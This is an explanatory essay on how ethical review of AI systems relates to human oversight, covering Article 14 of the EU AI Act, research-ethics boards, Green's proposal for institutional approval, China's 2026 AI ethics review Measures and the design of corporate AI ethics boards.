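# Ethical review of AI systems and its relation to human oversight

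## What human oversight and ethical review each do

Ethical review of an AI system is a structured examination of whether and how an organisation should build or use it. Reviewers look at the system's purpose, its effects on people and its safeguards, usually before anyone relies on it. Human oversight takes place once the system is in use. The organisation assigns people to monitor it and gives them the power to question, override or stop it. Many laws and company policies rely on these people, but advocates of ethics boards, impact assessments and approval committees argue that some questions never reach them, above all whether the organisation should use the system in the first place.

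A profiling algorithm used in Poland illustrates this gap. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Poland's public employment offices used the algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support a person received. Advisers in the offices could formally override the algorithm's choice, but each override corrected only one person's case, and even many overrides could not settle whether the state should ration help by profile.

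### Human oversight in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets out in some detail what an overseer must be able to do. Its duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring and policing. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other safeguards have done their work. Some measures the provider builds into the product. Others it specifies, and the deployer carries them out. The people on duty must be in a position to:

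- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decline to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

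For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this rule where they consider it disproportionate. None of this is binding yet. The annotated *Article 14* on the website AI Act Documents lists starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers products already under EU safety law.

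Article 14 gives overseers real powers, including a stop button whose effect extends beyond a single case. But the article deals with risks that arise when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in foreseeable ways, and it takes that purpose as given. Although an overseer can refuse to follow a risk score, Article 14 does not make that person responsible for deciding whether the organisation should score people.

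Lawyers and scholars also disagree about what the overseer is there to achieve. Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, finds several goals in the literature, each of which he says is hard to show the value of: better system performance, the value of having a human agent take part, and a place to locate responsibility inside an automated workflow. The EDPS is more practical and treats risk reduction as the main goal. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, it says that oversight is effective only if the overseer has a means to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Even when these conditions are met, the EDPS counts oversight as one safeguard among several, partly because overseers often miss errors or let them pass.

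### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

"Human oversight" covers at least three arrangements, and their usual labels don't make the differences clear. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* defines them plainly. With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system in real time. With a human in command, people shape how the organisation uses and evaluates the system over time, considering its overall goals and its effect on society.

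*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the loop metaphor with a causal question: would the system produce a decision if the person did nothing? A person who must act before the system can produce a decision is a gate, while one who can redirect the process but isn't needed for it to run is a switch. In the paper's example, a self-driving car waits for the driver to confirm a lane change, which makes the driver a gate, but picks its own route unless the driver objects, which makes the driver a switch. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to be either, but someone can set its sensitivity beforehand and revise the setting after seeing how the car behaves.

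Periodic review, such as reading the logs once a week, comes too late to stop the system from rejecting a particular applicant, but the reviewer can get the system retrained. The reviewer can also see patterns that single cases hide, such as a higher rejection rate for one group. Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that effective oversight usually needs several layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. A system designer watches for model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and retrains the model. A compliance officer reads patient reports and can order the retraining.

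Researchers disagree about which form of oversight protects people best. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the form to the risk, with approval of individual decisions for high and medium risk and monitoring for low risk. That ranking holds only if the person approving pays attention. Baum and Laux point out that someone who must click "approve" on every file can end up doing so mechanically, and that a well-prepared monitor may protect people better. They apply this point to two EU laws. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a perfunctory click might satisfy that wording. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to be effective. Their argument is conceptual and offers no new measurements, but it fits the text of Article 14, which does not require a person to approve each ordinary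 decision.

Of the three arrangements, the New Zealand version of "human in command" comes closest to ethical review because it covers goals and social impact. Kandikatla and Radeljić use the term differently. Their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which looks much more like a checkpoint for individual outputs.

### The other checks

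An ethics board is a standing group, inside or outside the organisation, that carries out ethical review or advises on it. Its power matters as much as its membership, because binding review can stop or change a project, while advisory review can only make recommendations. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

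An impact assessment is a written analysis, normally made before a system is used, of whom the system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. The AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out one kind, the fundamental rights impact assessment. A technical audit is narrower. Auditors test a system, its data or its records against stated criteria, such as error rates by group, and the result depends a good deal on who chose the criteria.

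Legal compliance means meeting the duties the law already imposes and being able to show it. The European Commission's *Article 26* page shows what this involves for a deployer of a high-risk system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign overseers who have competence, training, authority and support, and keep automatic logs for at least six months in most cases. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

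| Check | Question to answer | When it acts | Who does it | Evidence | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Is this output sound, and is the system working as it should? | During use | Staff whom the deployer assigns | Single outputs, alerts, logs | One decision, or the running system |
| Ethics board | Should the organisation build or use this, and on what terms? | Usually before launch, sometimes again after changes | A standing group of insiders, outsiders or both | Project plans, assessments, audit results, views of affected people | The whole project if its review is binding; nothing directly if advisory |
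| Impact assessment | Whom may the system affect, how, and what will the organisation do about it? | Normally before use | The organisation's own staff, sometimes with outside help | The planned use, the groups it touches, known harms | Nothing by itself; it gives managers, boards or regulators grounds to act |
| Technical audit | Does the system meet stated criteria? | Before release or at intervals | Internal or external testers | Test results, data, records | A release, where a rule or contract makes passing a condition |
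| Legal compliance | Does the organisation meet its legal duties? | From design to withdrawal | Lawyers and compliance officers, with regulators behind them | Documents, logs, registrations, incident reports | Unlawful use |

In practice, the kinds of review in these rows depend on one another. A board without an audit has to guess at error rates, and an auditor who hasn't been told which groups to compare may test the wrong thing. But only one row deals directly with whether to go ahead at all. A lawyer can answer that question when the law forbids the use, but when the use is lawful and the system is accurate, somebody still has to decide whether it is a good idea.

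### Where ethical review comes from

Most of these proposals are modeled on ethical review in medicine. After the Second World War, judges in Nuremberg tried physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The trials produced the Nuremberg Code of 1947, whose first standard is the voluntary consent of the subject. The Declaration of Helsinki followed in 1964. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) traces the later history. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher described a series of medical studies that had put patients at undue risk, often without telling them. Then the Tuskegee syphilis study came to light. For 40 years, American researchers had followed the disease in poor Black men, withholding effective treatment long after it became generally available.

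In July 1974 the US Congress passed the National Research Act, which created a national commission to identify the ethical principles behind research on human subjects. The commission published its answer, the Belmont Report, on 18 April 1979; the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the text online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commissioners thought that detailed rules often conflict or fail to fit complex situations, so they set out three broader principles and tied each to a practical requirement:

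- Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. It leads to informed consent.
- Beneficence means doing no harm, and making possible benefits as large and possible harms as small as one can. It leads to a systematic assessment of risks and benefits.
- Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. It leads to fair selection of subjects, so that researchers do not pick poor patients or prisoners because they are easy to find.

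The assessment of risks includes a question that advocates of AI review would like to borrow: whether the researchers need human subjects at all.

In American research, ethical principles are applied by institutional review boards, committees that must approve a study on human subjects before it starts. Such committees are older than the Belmont Report, but a regulation called the Common Rule gave them a standard form across federal agencies. HHS dates the first version to 1991 in its *Excerpts from the January 19, 2017 Revised Common Rule Preamble*. The current version, in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires each board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest must stand aside. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and it can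 later suspend one that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials can overrule the board's approval of a study but not its refusal. Jordan counted 11,913 registered boards in September 2019.

### Why most AI products fall outside these rules

An AI product can affect far more people than a clinical trial and never come before an institutional review board, because of the Common Rule's definitions. The rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if the department has taken steps to apply the rule. A company that builds a hiring tool with its own money will usually fall outside the rule for that reason alone, whereas a federally funded trial of a diagnostic system would be covered.

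The activity must also count as research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A firm that tests its model to improve its own product can say that it isn't seeking such knowledge. The Belmont Report had already separated research from practice, and it noted that a procedure is not research merely because it is new and untested. The research must involve a human subject, a living person with whom the investigator interacts or whose identifiable private information the investigator handles. Developers use public web pages and properly anonymized records in bulk, and these generally do not count as identifiable private information. The rule also excludes much of policing, because it does not cover information that criminal justice agencies collect under legal authority solely for their own work.

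Even when an AI project meets all these conditions, the board must, under the rule, exclude from its risk assessment the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy. Reviewers of a study on crime prediction would therefore weigh the risks to the people in the study but not the effects of police forces adopting the method. For an AI system, these later effects are often the main worry. The Belmont commissioners anticipated part of this problem. In a footnote, they declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and left it to a successor body.

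### Four disputed questions

Most people who write about AI governance want some mixture of the five checks. They disagree about how much each check can achieve, and these disagreements arise from four questions.

If trained overseers with time and authority can catch ethical failures in the system they operate, a separate ethical review has less to add.

An ethics board that only rereads the compliance file and the error rates adds little to what lawyers and auditors already do. Its defenders therefore have to say what else it should examine.

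Whether a review changes what an organisation builds or uses depends partly on the reviewers' authority. An institutional review board can refuse a study, but managers can disregard an advisory board's advice.

Who answers for a review that is ignored or wrong is a matter of institutional accountability, an organisation's duty to explain its decisions to a body that can question it and impose consequences. Kandikatla and Radeljić relay a warning from health care that clinicians and even patients can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures that began inside an opaque system. A review committee could spread that blame more fairly, or it could become another group for the organisation to blame.

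## The view that a system needs approval before it is used

Researchers may not start a study until an institutional review board approves it. Some scholars and at least one government want a similar requirement for AI. An organisation would have to justify using a system before signing contracts and rebuilding its routines around the software. If it could not, the system would stay out of use, and nobody would have to rely on an overseer to catch the system's mistakes.

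Supporters of prior approval disagree about who should grant it. Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, would give the final say to the public or its elected representatives. China assigns approval to ethics committees set up by the organisations that develop AI, and has government-organised experts check the riskiest projects. Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas would rely on expert boards whose rulings become precedents.

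### Public approval of government algorithms

Green (2022) makes the fullest argument for requiring approval before a system is used, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten were manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk assessment tools, which predict outcomes such as whether a defendant will be arrested or whether the authorities will remove a child from home.

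Green sorted the documents by the principle each relies on. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that an official keeps discretion over the outcome. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of these seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest it means that an official can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and considers other information.

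Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm delivers a particular prediction. His criticism therefore applies to people who approve or override single cases, and much less to those who monitor a system over months. He relies partly on experiments in which people judged algorithmic advice badly. He also argues that oversight rules make a doubtful tool look safe enough to adopt and let its owners blame the person using it when it does harm. These arguments would hold even if people judged the advice well.

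Green finds the first problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case before the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges, when sentencing, to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of arrest, as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns raised about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green thinks this reasoning is circular. Judges have no reason to look at a score that may never change a sentence. If it may change one, the court first had to decide whether COMPAS was good enough and whether an algorithm should affect a person's sentence at all, but it relied on judges' discretion instead.

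The second problem appears in the first known American arrest caused by a faulty facial recognition match, that of a Black man in Detroit. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who described "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" on television. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. A more careful detective might have prevented this arrest, but the department would still have had the system. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose to use a poorly tested technology, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

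Austria's public employment service is a milder example. It praised its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm merely a "second opinion" that a person reviews. Green suspects that better oversight would strengthen this defence, because effective quality control would make it harder for critics to argue that an agency should not use such a tool at all.

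These cases show officials and companies using human oversight to protect themselves. They don't show that an agency would have rejected the tool without an oversight rule, and Green doesn't measure how often such rules lead agencies to adopt tools they would otherwise reject. But his main point, that overseers don't get to decide whether the police should be scanning faces, doesn't depend on how often this happens.

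### What the agency has to prove

Green calls his alternative "institutional oversight". Under it, an agency must write a report justifying the use of an algorithm in high-stakes decisions before using it. The report starts with red lines, which are uses that the law should ban however accurate the algorithms become. Green cites scholars and community groups who count facial recognition and predictive policing among these uses.

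If the use crosses no red line, the agency looks at two things. One is how much discretion the decision needs. An official needs a lot of it when the aims are vague or in conflict and individual cases are hard to classify in advance. The other is how trustworthy the algorithm is. By this Green means the evidence for it, and not whether staff happen to trust it, since people often trust poor algorithms and ignore good ones. Developers must have tested it for accuracy and fairness on the task at hand, using data that really measure the outcome of interest. The source code, training data and development process must be open to inspection, and the standard of proof rises with the stakes. Green then crosses the two considerations:

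| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **The algorithm is not trustworthy** | People decide, alone or for the most part. The algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit. | People decide alone. |
| **The algorithm is trustworthy** | The algorithm decides, alone or for the most part. | People decide, alone or for the most part. The algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit. |

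A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial needs much discretion, because the judge has to balance the risk of a new offence against considerations that a risk score leaves out. Even if the score is accurate, this decision belongs in the bottom right cell, where the judge decides without the score unless research shows that judges do better with it. In the bottom left cell, the algorithm makes the decision, and Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. He treats the four cells as the corners of a continuous range, since many real decisions fall between them.

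The table is reliable only if the agency describes its own work accurately. An employment office could describe sorting job seekers as a routine prediction, while an adviser who meets them might say each case calls for judgement. An office that hopes to save staff time has an obvious reason to prefer the first description.

If people will use an algorithm to make decisions, the agency must also show that the two can work together. Green assumes that a proposed form of oversight doesn't work unless the agency proves otherwise, and he proposes a sequence of experiments to test it. Developers first try the tool on laypeople in a lab or on an online platform, which is quick and shows where the collaboration fails. They and the agency then test it on practitioners, such as judges or caseworkers. The agency adopts the tool only if the results suggest that decisions will improve and that staff can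 oversee the algorithm as planned. After adoption, the agency continues to monitor the tool's use, for instance by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another. Writing in 2022, Green found no policy that required such tests before deployment.

All this testing takes time, and delay can hurt people too. Green accepts evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. If a tool is better than the officials it would assist, the delay harms the people whom those officials misjudge during the testing. Green's proposal partly addresses this problem, because the procedure applies only above a certain level of risk and an agency that rejects one algorithm can still reform its work in other ways. But he doesn't estimate how long the experiments would take or what they would cost, so it is hard to say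 how many useful tools they would delay.

### Who speaks for the public

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report. It may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body has reviewed and approved the report. For city departments, Green's model is the Surveillance Technology Ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A department that wants a surveillance technology must first send the city council a report on the technology's proposed uses, its impacts and how the department will govern it. The report is public, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before approving or rejecting the proposal.

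For state and federal agencies, Green suggests something like notice-and-comment, the procedure American agencies use to make regulations. The agency announces a proposal, takes public comments and explains how the final version responds to them. Courts often check whether it did so. This is a weaker check than the one in Cambridge, where the city council can refuse approval. Under notice-and-comment, the agency still makes the decision, and commenters can only make it awkward for the agency to ignore them.

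Neither procedure guarantees that the people who speak are the people the system will affect. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by AI policy committees in American states and found that industry had disproportionate influence. The committees mostly treated AI as unavoidable and rarely considered slowing or refusing it. They also tended to describe harm as something that happens to individuals, which led them to recommend risk assessments of models and leave broader structural questions aside. The finding is only suggestive, because these committees advised on policy and did not rule on particular systems. Still, lobbyists who can dominate a committee on AI in general can probably also attend a hearing on a single contract.

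A majority can also approve a system that mainly burdens a minority. Red lines offer some protection because they rule out certain uses before anybody votes. Green concedes that robust public participation in these decisions is still an open challenge. He also applies his standard of evidence unevenly, since he wants agencies to prove by experiment that human overseers are effective but recommends the Cambridge procedure without reporting any results from it.

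### China's committees and the order of review

China already has a national approval procedure. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government bodies issued trial Measures on AI ethics review on 20 March 2026 and published them on 3 April. The state news agency Xinhua called the Measures a guideline in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), but they impose duties and took effect on the day they were issued. The Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reprints the full Chinese text in its newsletter *清风物语* (2026), and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) offers an unofficial English translation.

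The Measures cover scientific research, technological development and similar activities in China that may raise ethical risks, for example to human dignity, public order, health or the environment. The review requirement therefore falls on developers. A public office that buys a finished profiling tool would not obviously need a review, although Green wants the review at that point. Developers do have to tell the reviewers where they expect people to use the product and on whom.

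A developer doesn't always need its own committee. The Measures refer to the Ministry of Science and Technology's general rules on research ethics, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), which require an organisation working in AI to set one up if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. Geopolitechs therefore seems to overstate the requirement when it writes that every company engaged in AI development must set up a committee.

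The procedure begins when the person in charge of a project applies to the organisation's committee. If the organisation has no committee, or its committee can't carry out the review, the application goes to an outside service centre, which local authorities or ministries can establish. The applicant submits a plan that covers, among other things, the funding, algorithm, data sources, testing methods and intended products. The application also includes an assessment of the ethical risks, plans for monitoring and emergencies, and a pledge to respect research ethics.

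The committee first decides whether to accept the application and which procedure fits the risk. Under the general procedure at least five members must attend, and between them they must cover AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They may invite outside advisers who have no direct interest in the project, but the advisers don't vote. The members look mainly at six matters:

- **Human well-being.** Does the project have scientific and social value, and do its benefits justify its risks?
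- **Fairness.** Did the developers choose the training data sensibly, and have they taken steps against bias and "algorithmic exploitation", a problem that Geopolitechs links to ride-hailing and food delivery platforms?
- **Control and reliability.** Will the system cope with extreme conditions and interference, and can its users control it and intervene?
- **Transparency.** Do the developers reasonably disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, and do they use effective technical means to make it explainable?
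- **Traceable responsibility.** Do logs cover the data, the algorithms and each stage of the system, and are the staff qualified?
- **Privacy.** Do the developers sufficiently protect personal data?

The question about well-being goes beyond what Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires of an overseer, because it allows a committee to conclude that a lawful and accurate system isn't worth building. Human control is also on the list. But a committee only has to check whether users can intervene, and the Measures don't require the trials Green wants to test whether users would intervene well.

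The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to decide, or longer in complex cases. It can approve the project, refuse it, or send it back for changes. According to the Chinese text, a project sent back for changes must be reviewed again, although Geopolitechs translates this outcome as "approval after modification", which sounds like conditional approval. An applicant who objects to a decision has three working days to appeal to the committee or centre that made it, which must make a new decision within seven working days if the grounds are sufficient.

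After approval, the project's leader must report changes in risk. The committee must normally review the project again at least every 12 months, and it can suspend or terminate the work. Organisations that break the rules face penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress.

### The second look, and the way around it

Three kinds of development need expert re-examination after the committee has cleared them. The industry ministry's explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), lists them as follows:

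- systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise society through public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health.

The organisation applies for this second review. State enterprises and institutions under the central government apply to the relevant ministry, and all others apply to the provincial authorities. A panel of experts checks whether the committee's first opinion complied with the rules and was reasonable, and replies within 30 days. The committee then makes its decision based on the panel's view. It has to follow these projects more closely, normally checking them at least once every six months.

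China already regulates generative AI services, recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and similar media. Under Article 26, a project may skip expert re-examination if those rules require the developer to register, file or obtain a licence, and make ethical compliance part of the check. The ministry presents this as a way to ease the burden on companies. The committee must still do its own review. But many systems that can sway public opinion presumably fall under one of these regimes, so much of the second category may never reach an expert panel. How much ethical scrutiny those projects get then depends on the officials who handle the filings.

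The rules are clearly meant to limit delay. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, a small change to an approved plan that doesn't worsen its balance of risk and benefit, or a routine follow-up. If either member objects or the two disagree, the project moves to the general procedure. In a public emergency, the review should take no more than 72 hours, or 36 if an expert panel still has to review the project. Outside an emergency, the review of a listed system will take about two months if nobody asks for more documents.

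Organisations working on a joint project may also recognise each other's reviews. This saves time, but it makes the arrangement depend on the weakest committee. Liu Junrong, who heads a humanities and social science institute at Guangzhou Medical University, told Zhang (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that the ability of ethics committees varies widely between institutions. Liu was speaking of medical ethics, where China has had more practice. He added that recognising another body's review doesn't remove the need for review.

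### Applicants, the state and everyone else

A committee inside the developer can easily come to share the developer's hopes for a project. The Measures require the organisation to protect the committee's independence, but the organisation also provides the committee's staff, offices and budget. Service centres are somewhat more independent, and no centre may both review and re-examine the same project. But they take commissions from the organisations whose projects they judge, and a centre known for refusing approval may receive few commissions.

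The state could also capture the process. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated an earlier draft of the Measures as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. According to CSET's introduction, reviewers were to confirm that a technology doesn't endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. The six matters in the final text don't mention the Party. But "public order" is among the risks that bring a project under the Measures, and software that can mobilise public opinion is listed for a second review by a panel that the government organises. Reviewers who can stop a manipulative app could use the same power to stop one that helps citizens organise a protest. This suggests that an approval process is only as trustworthy as the body that appoints the reviewers. It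 doesn't count against approval as such, since Green's plan would leave the decision to a council that voters can replace.

The public has a small role in the review process. The government invited comments on the draft in a consultation that closed on 22 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on trial measures* (2025). Once a project is under review, however, the right of appeal belongs to the applicant. Someone worried about a system can report a breach of the rules, but the Measures give them no way to contest an approval that followed the rules.

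Pilots began soon after publication. The ministry issued a notice on 9 May 2026, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) says the pilots take place in provinces with national pilot zones for the AI industry. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) adds that companies and research institutions in the pilot must carry out reviews. The programme was to run from 1 June to 30 November, with one or two cities in each province. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026), written for European standards bodies, lists targets including at least three expert reviews, more than five technical standards and a database of ethical risk cases. The ministry checks progress every month, and regions that do well get publicity and preferential funding. In late August, the ministry told a press conference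 that several cities were carrying out reviews (Jiang, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*, 2026).

A city could meet all of those targets by holding reviews and writing standards, without refusing or changing a single project. The final reports will therefore need to include the committees' decisions so that readers can judge whether the committees control which projects go ahead.

### Expert boards that build up precedent

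China uses a short official list to decide which systems need a second review. The EU AI Act relies on longer lists in its annexes, and these are hard to apply. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) cites a study in which the appliedAI Institute for Europe tried to classify more than 100 AI systems. The institute rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises the Act for failing to classify risks case by case and for paying too little attention to benefits and empirical evidence. It argues that this leads to too much regulation in some areas and too little in others.

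Llopis, Prastacos and Vonortas (2026), in *A Review-Based Regulatory Framework for AI*, propose to keep the Act's risk tiers but have expert boards assign systems to them, building up the classification through precedent. A board can wait for the first system of a new kind, study it and give its reasons, whereas a legislature that writes a list has to foresee what developers will invent. Later boards start from that ruling and depart from it when a new system differs in a way that matters. Llopis et al. base their proposal on the review boards and drug regulators of the twentieth century, which faced a similar problem in medicine, and think that structure coped well with technologies its founders could not have predicted, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

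They also want to change whom review protects. The Belmont Report's principles protect the human subjects of a study. Llopis and colleagues introduce a parallel concept, the "object of research", which covers everyone an AI system affects, including direct users, third parties the system acts on, and whole populations affected by large-scale deployment. The man Detroit's police arrested had never used their facial recognition system or enrolled in any study, but he would count as a third party.

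This would close one of the gaps that let AI products escape the Common Rule. Another gap would remain because boards are instructed to leave long-range effects out of the risk assessment. A board could hardly protect whole populations while ignoring those effects, so anyone who borrows the American model would have to drop that instruction.

The proposal has several predecessors. Jordan's 2019 design for an AI research committee also drew on the committees that oversee animal experiments and biological hazards. At a congressional hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested modelling a regime for large-scale AI deployment on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Later that year, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* used interviews with 20 experts to examine how the FDA's model might apply to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers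 build many products. Llopis and colleagues add the idea of basing the classification on the boards' past decisions.

Pairing review boards with a regulator like the FDA has the practical advantage of reaching privately funded work. The Institute for Progress explains that since 1981 the FDA has required ethical review and informed consent for every clinical investigation of a product it regulates, whoever pays for it. A drug company that wants to sell in the United States therefore can't avoid the review board by using its own money. The same condition on access to the AI market would cover the privately funded hiring tool that the Common Rule misses.

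The history of both models also gives reasons for doubt. According to the Institute for Progress, unpaid faculty volunteers on early American review boards judged their colleagues' work under federal offices with little authority. The boards were mostly left to themselves and interpreted complex regulations subjectively. Precedent can't develop in such conditions. It would require boards to publish their reasons, which companies may resist to protect trade secrets, and someone to resolve cases where two boards classify the same kind of system differently. Until enough rulings exist, applicants would also know less about their duties than they do under a written list.

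Speed is another concern. Eto, Miller, Lifson and colleagues (2026) write that traditional review boards struggle to keep pace with AI in health care, which can cause delays and gaps in risk assessment. The FDA's regulation of medical devices also looks less adaptable than the CRISPR example. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, points out that the agency's framework for devices dates from 1976 and has changed relatively little, while the definition of a device has expanded greatly. The FDA now assesses neural networks with billions of parameters through pathways meant for catheters and leg braces. A body that reasons from earlier cases risks the same mismatch if it treats a new system as a version of something it already knows.

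Llopis and colleagues would extend protection to communities that research ethics has so far overlooked, but protection does not in itself give those communities a say. An expert board would have decided for the people of Detroit how much risk facial recognition posed. Under Green's plan, residents could have asked their city council to reject it.

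## The view that organisations should have their own ethics boards

Some scholars and consultants want organisations to have their own ethics boards, whose members could read confidential plans and object to a project before outsiders hear of it. By the time a city council votes on facial recognition, for example, the product is usually close to finished. The developer has already chosen the training data and promised features to customers, and starting again would be expensive.

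In theory, company directors could do this themselves, since they set strategy and can replace senior executives. But Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that many directors work part-time and depend on management for information. An ethics board would give directors another source. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier think most ethics boards support or duplicate work that someone else in the company already does, and that the duplication is worthwhile when the stakes are high.

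### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues write for companies that build the most advanced AI systems. They are much more concerned with harm to large numbers of people than with a firm's reputation. They divide the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

The responsibilities of ethics boards can differ widely. One that advises the directors can question the research agenda, a military partnership or a new investor who might put profit before safety. These decisions affect many later products, and the people overseeing a running system have no part in them. But directors can ignore the advice. It helps if the ethics board reports directly to a risk committee of directors. A framework from Jeff Saviano's research team, described by MIT Sloan, likewise recommends a technology or AI committee at that level.

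A board that reviews individual releases can act while the company is still able to withhold a model or limit access to it. Such reviews take technical knowledge and a lot of time. Members can also help with risk assessments, for instance by spotting a missing hazard or trying to bypass a safety filter, although other teams may then check less carefully. A board can also protect whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues imagine an engineer who finds a severe flaw and whose research lead threatens to fire them for speaking up. A trusted board could take the matter to the directors.

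The other four choices involve these trade-offs:

| Choice | Option | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal structure | A group of employees | Members know the company and get information easily | Management can dismiss them or close the board |
| | A separate legal entity | More independence, and a contract that binds the company | Members learn about the company more slowly, and few companies will agree to it |
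| Membership | The company appoints every member | The company can choose the expertise it needs | It can steer the board over time |
| | The board chooses new members | The board stays more independent | Poor first appointments are hard to put right |
| | Part-time members | Experts are easier to recruit | They have little time for complex cases |
| | Full-time members | They can study cases closely | They are expensive and hard to find |
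| Decision-making | Advisory | Companies accept it more readily | They can ignore the advice |
| | Binding | The board is likely to have more effect | Companies resist giving up control |
| Resources | Direct funding from the company | It is simple to arrange | The company can use the money as leverage |
| | Funding through a trust, years ahead | The company has less leverage | It must commit the money early |
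| | Information from management | It is convenient | It may be late, selective or buried in long documents |
| | Information the board gathers itself | It may be less biased | It takes time, and some records stay out of reach |

A company's promise to obey its ethics board's votes means little if product managers decide which projects the board sees, because they can submit the harmless projects and withhold the doubtful ones. Even a respected board can be bypassed, as when Axon, which sells equipment to police forces, announced taser-equipped drones for schools without first consulting its board. For binding votes to be effective, either a rule must specify which cases go to the board or its members must have the right to choose them. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, has a committee of its own members that sets the criteria for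 selecting cases.

A board's power to bind the company also depends on its legal structure. An internal board usually has no legal means to enforce its decisions. A board set up as a separate entity can have a contract with the company, but Schuett and colleagues expect that a company that broke the contract would typically owe only compensation and could still launch the product. Company law offers stronger rights. The AI developer Anthropic gave a special class of shares to a separate trust, which uses them to elect and remove directors. This gives the trustees influence over who runs the company rather than a vote on each new model.

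An ethics board's voting rules can decide whether a release goes ahead when members disagree. A board that is split evenly will let the release through if a two-thirds majority is needed to block it, but will stop it if that majority is needed to approve it.

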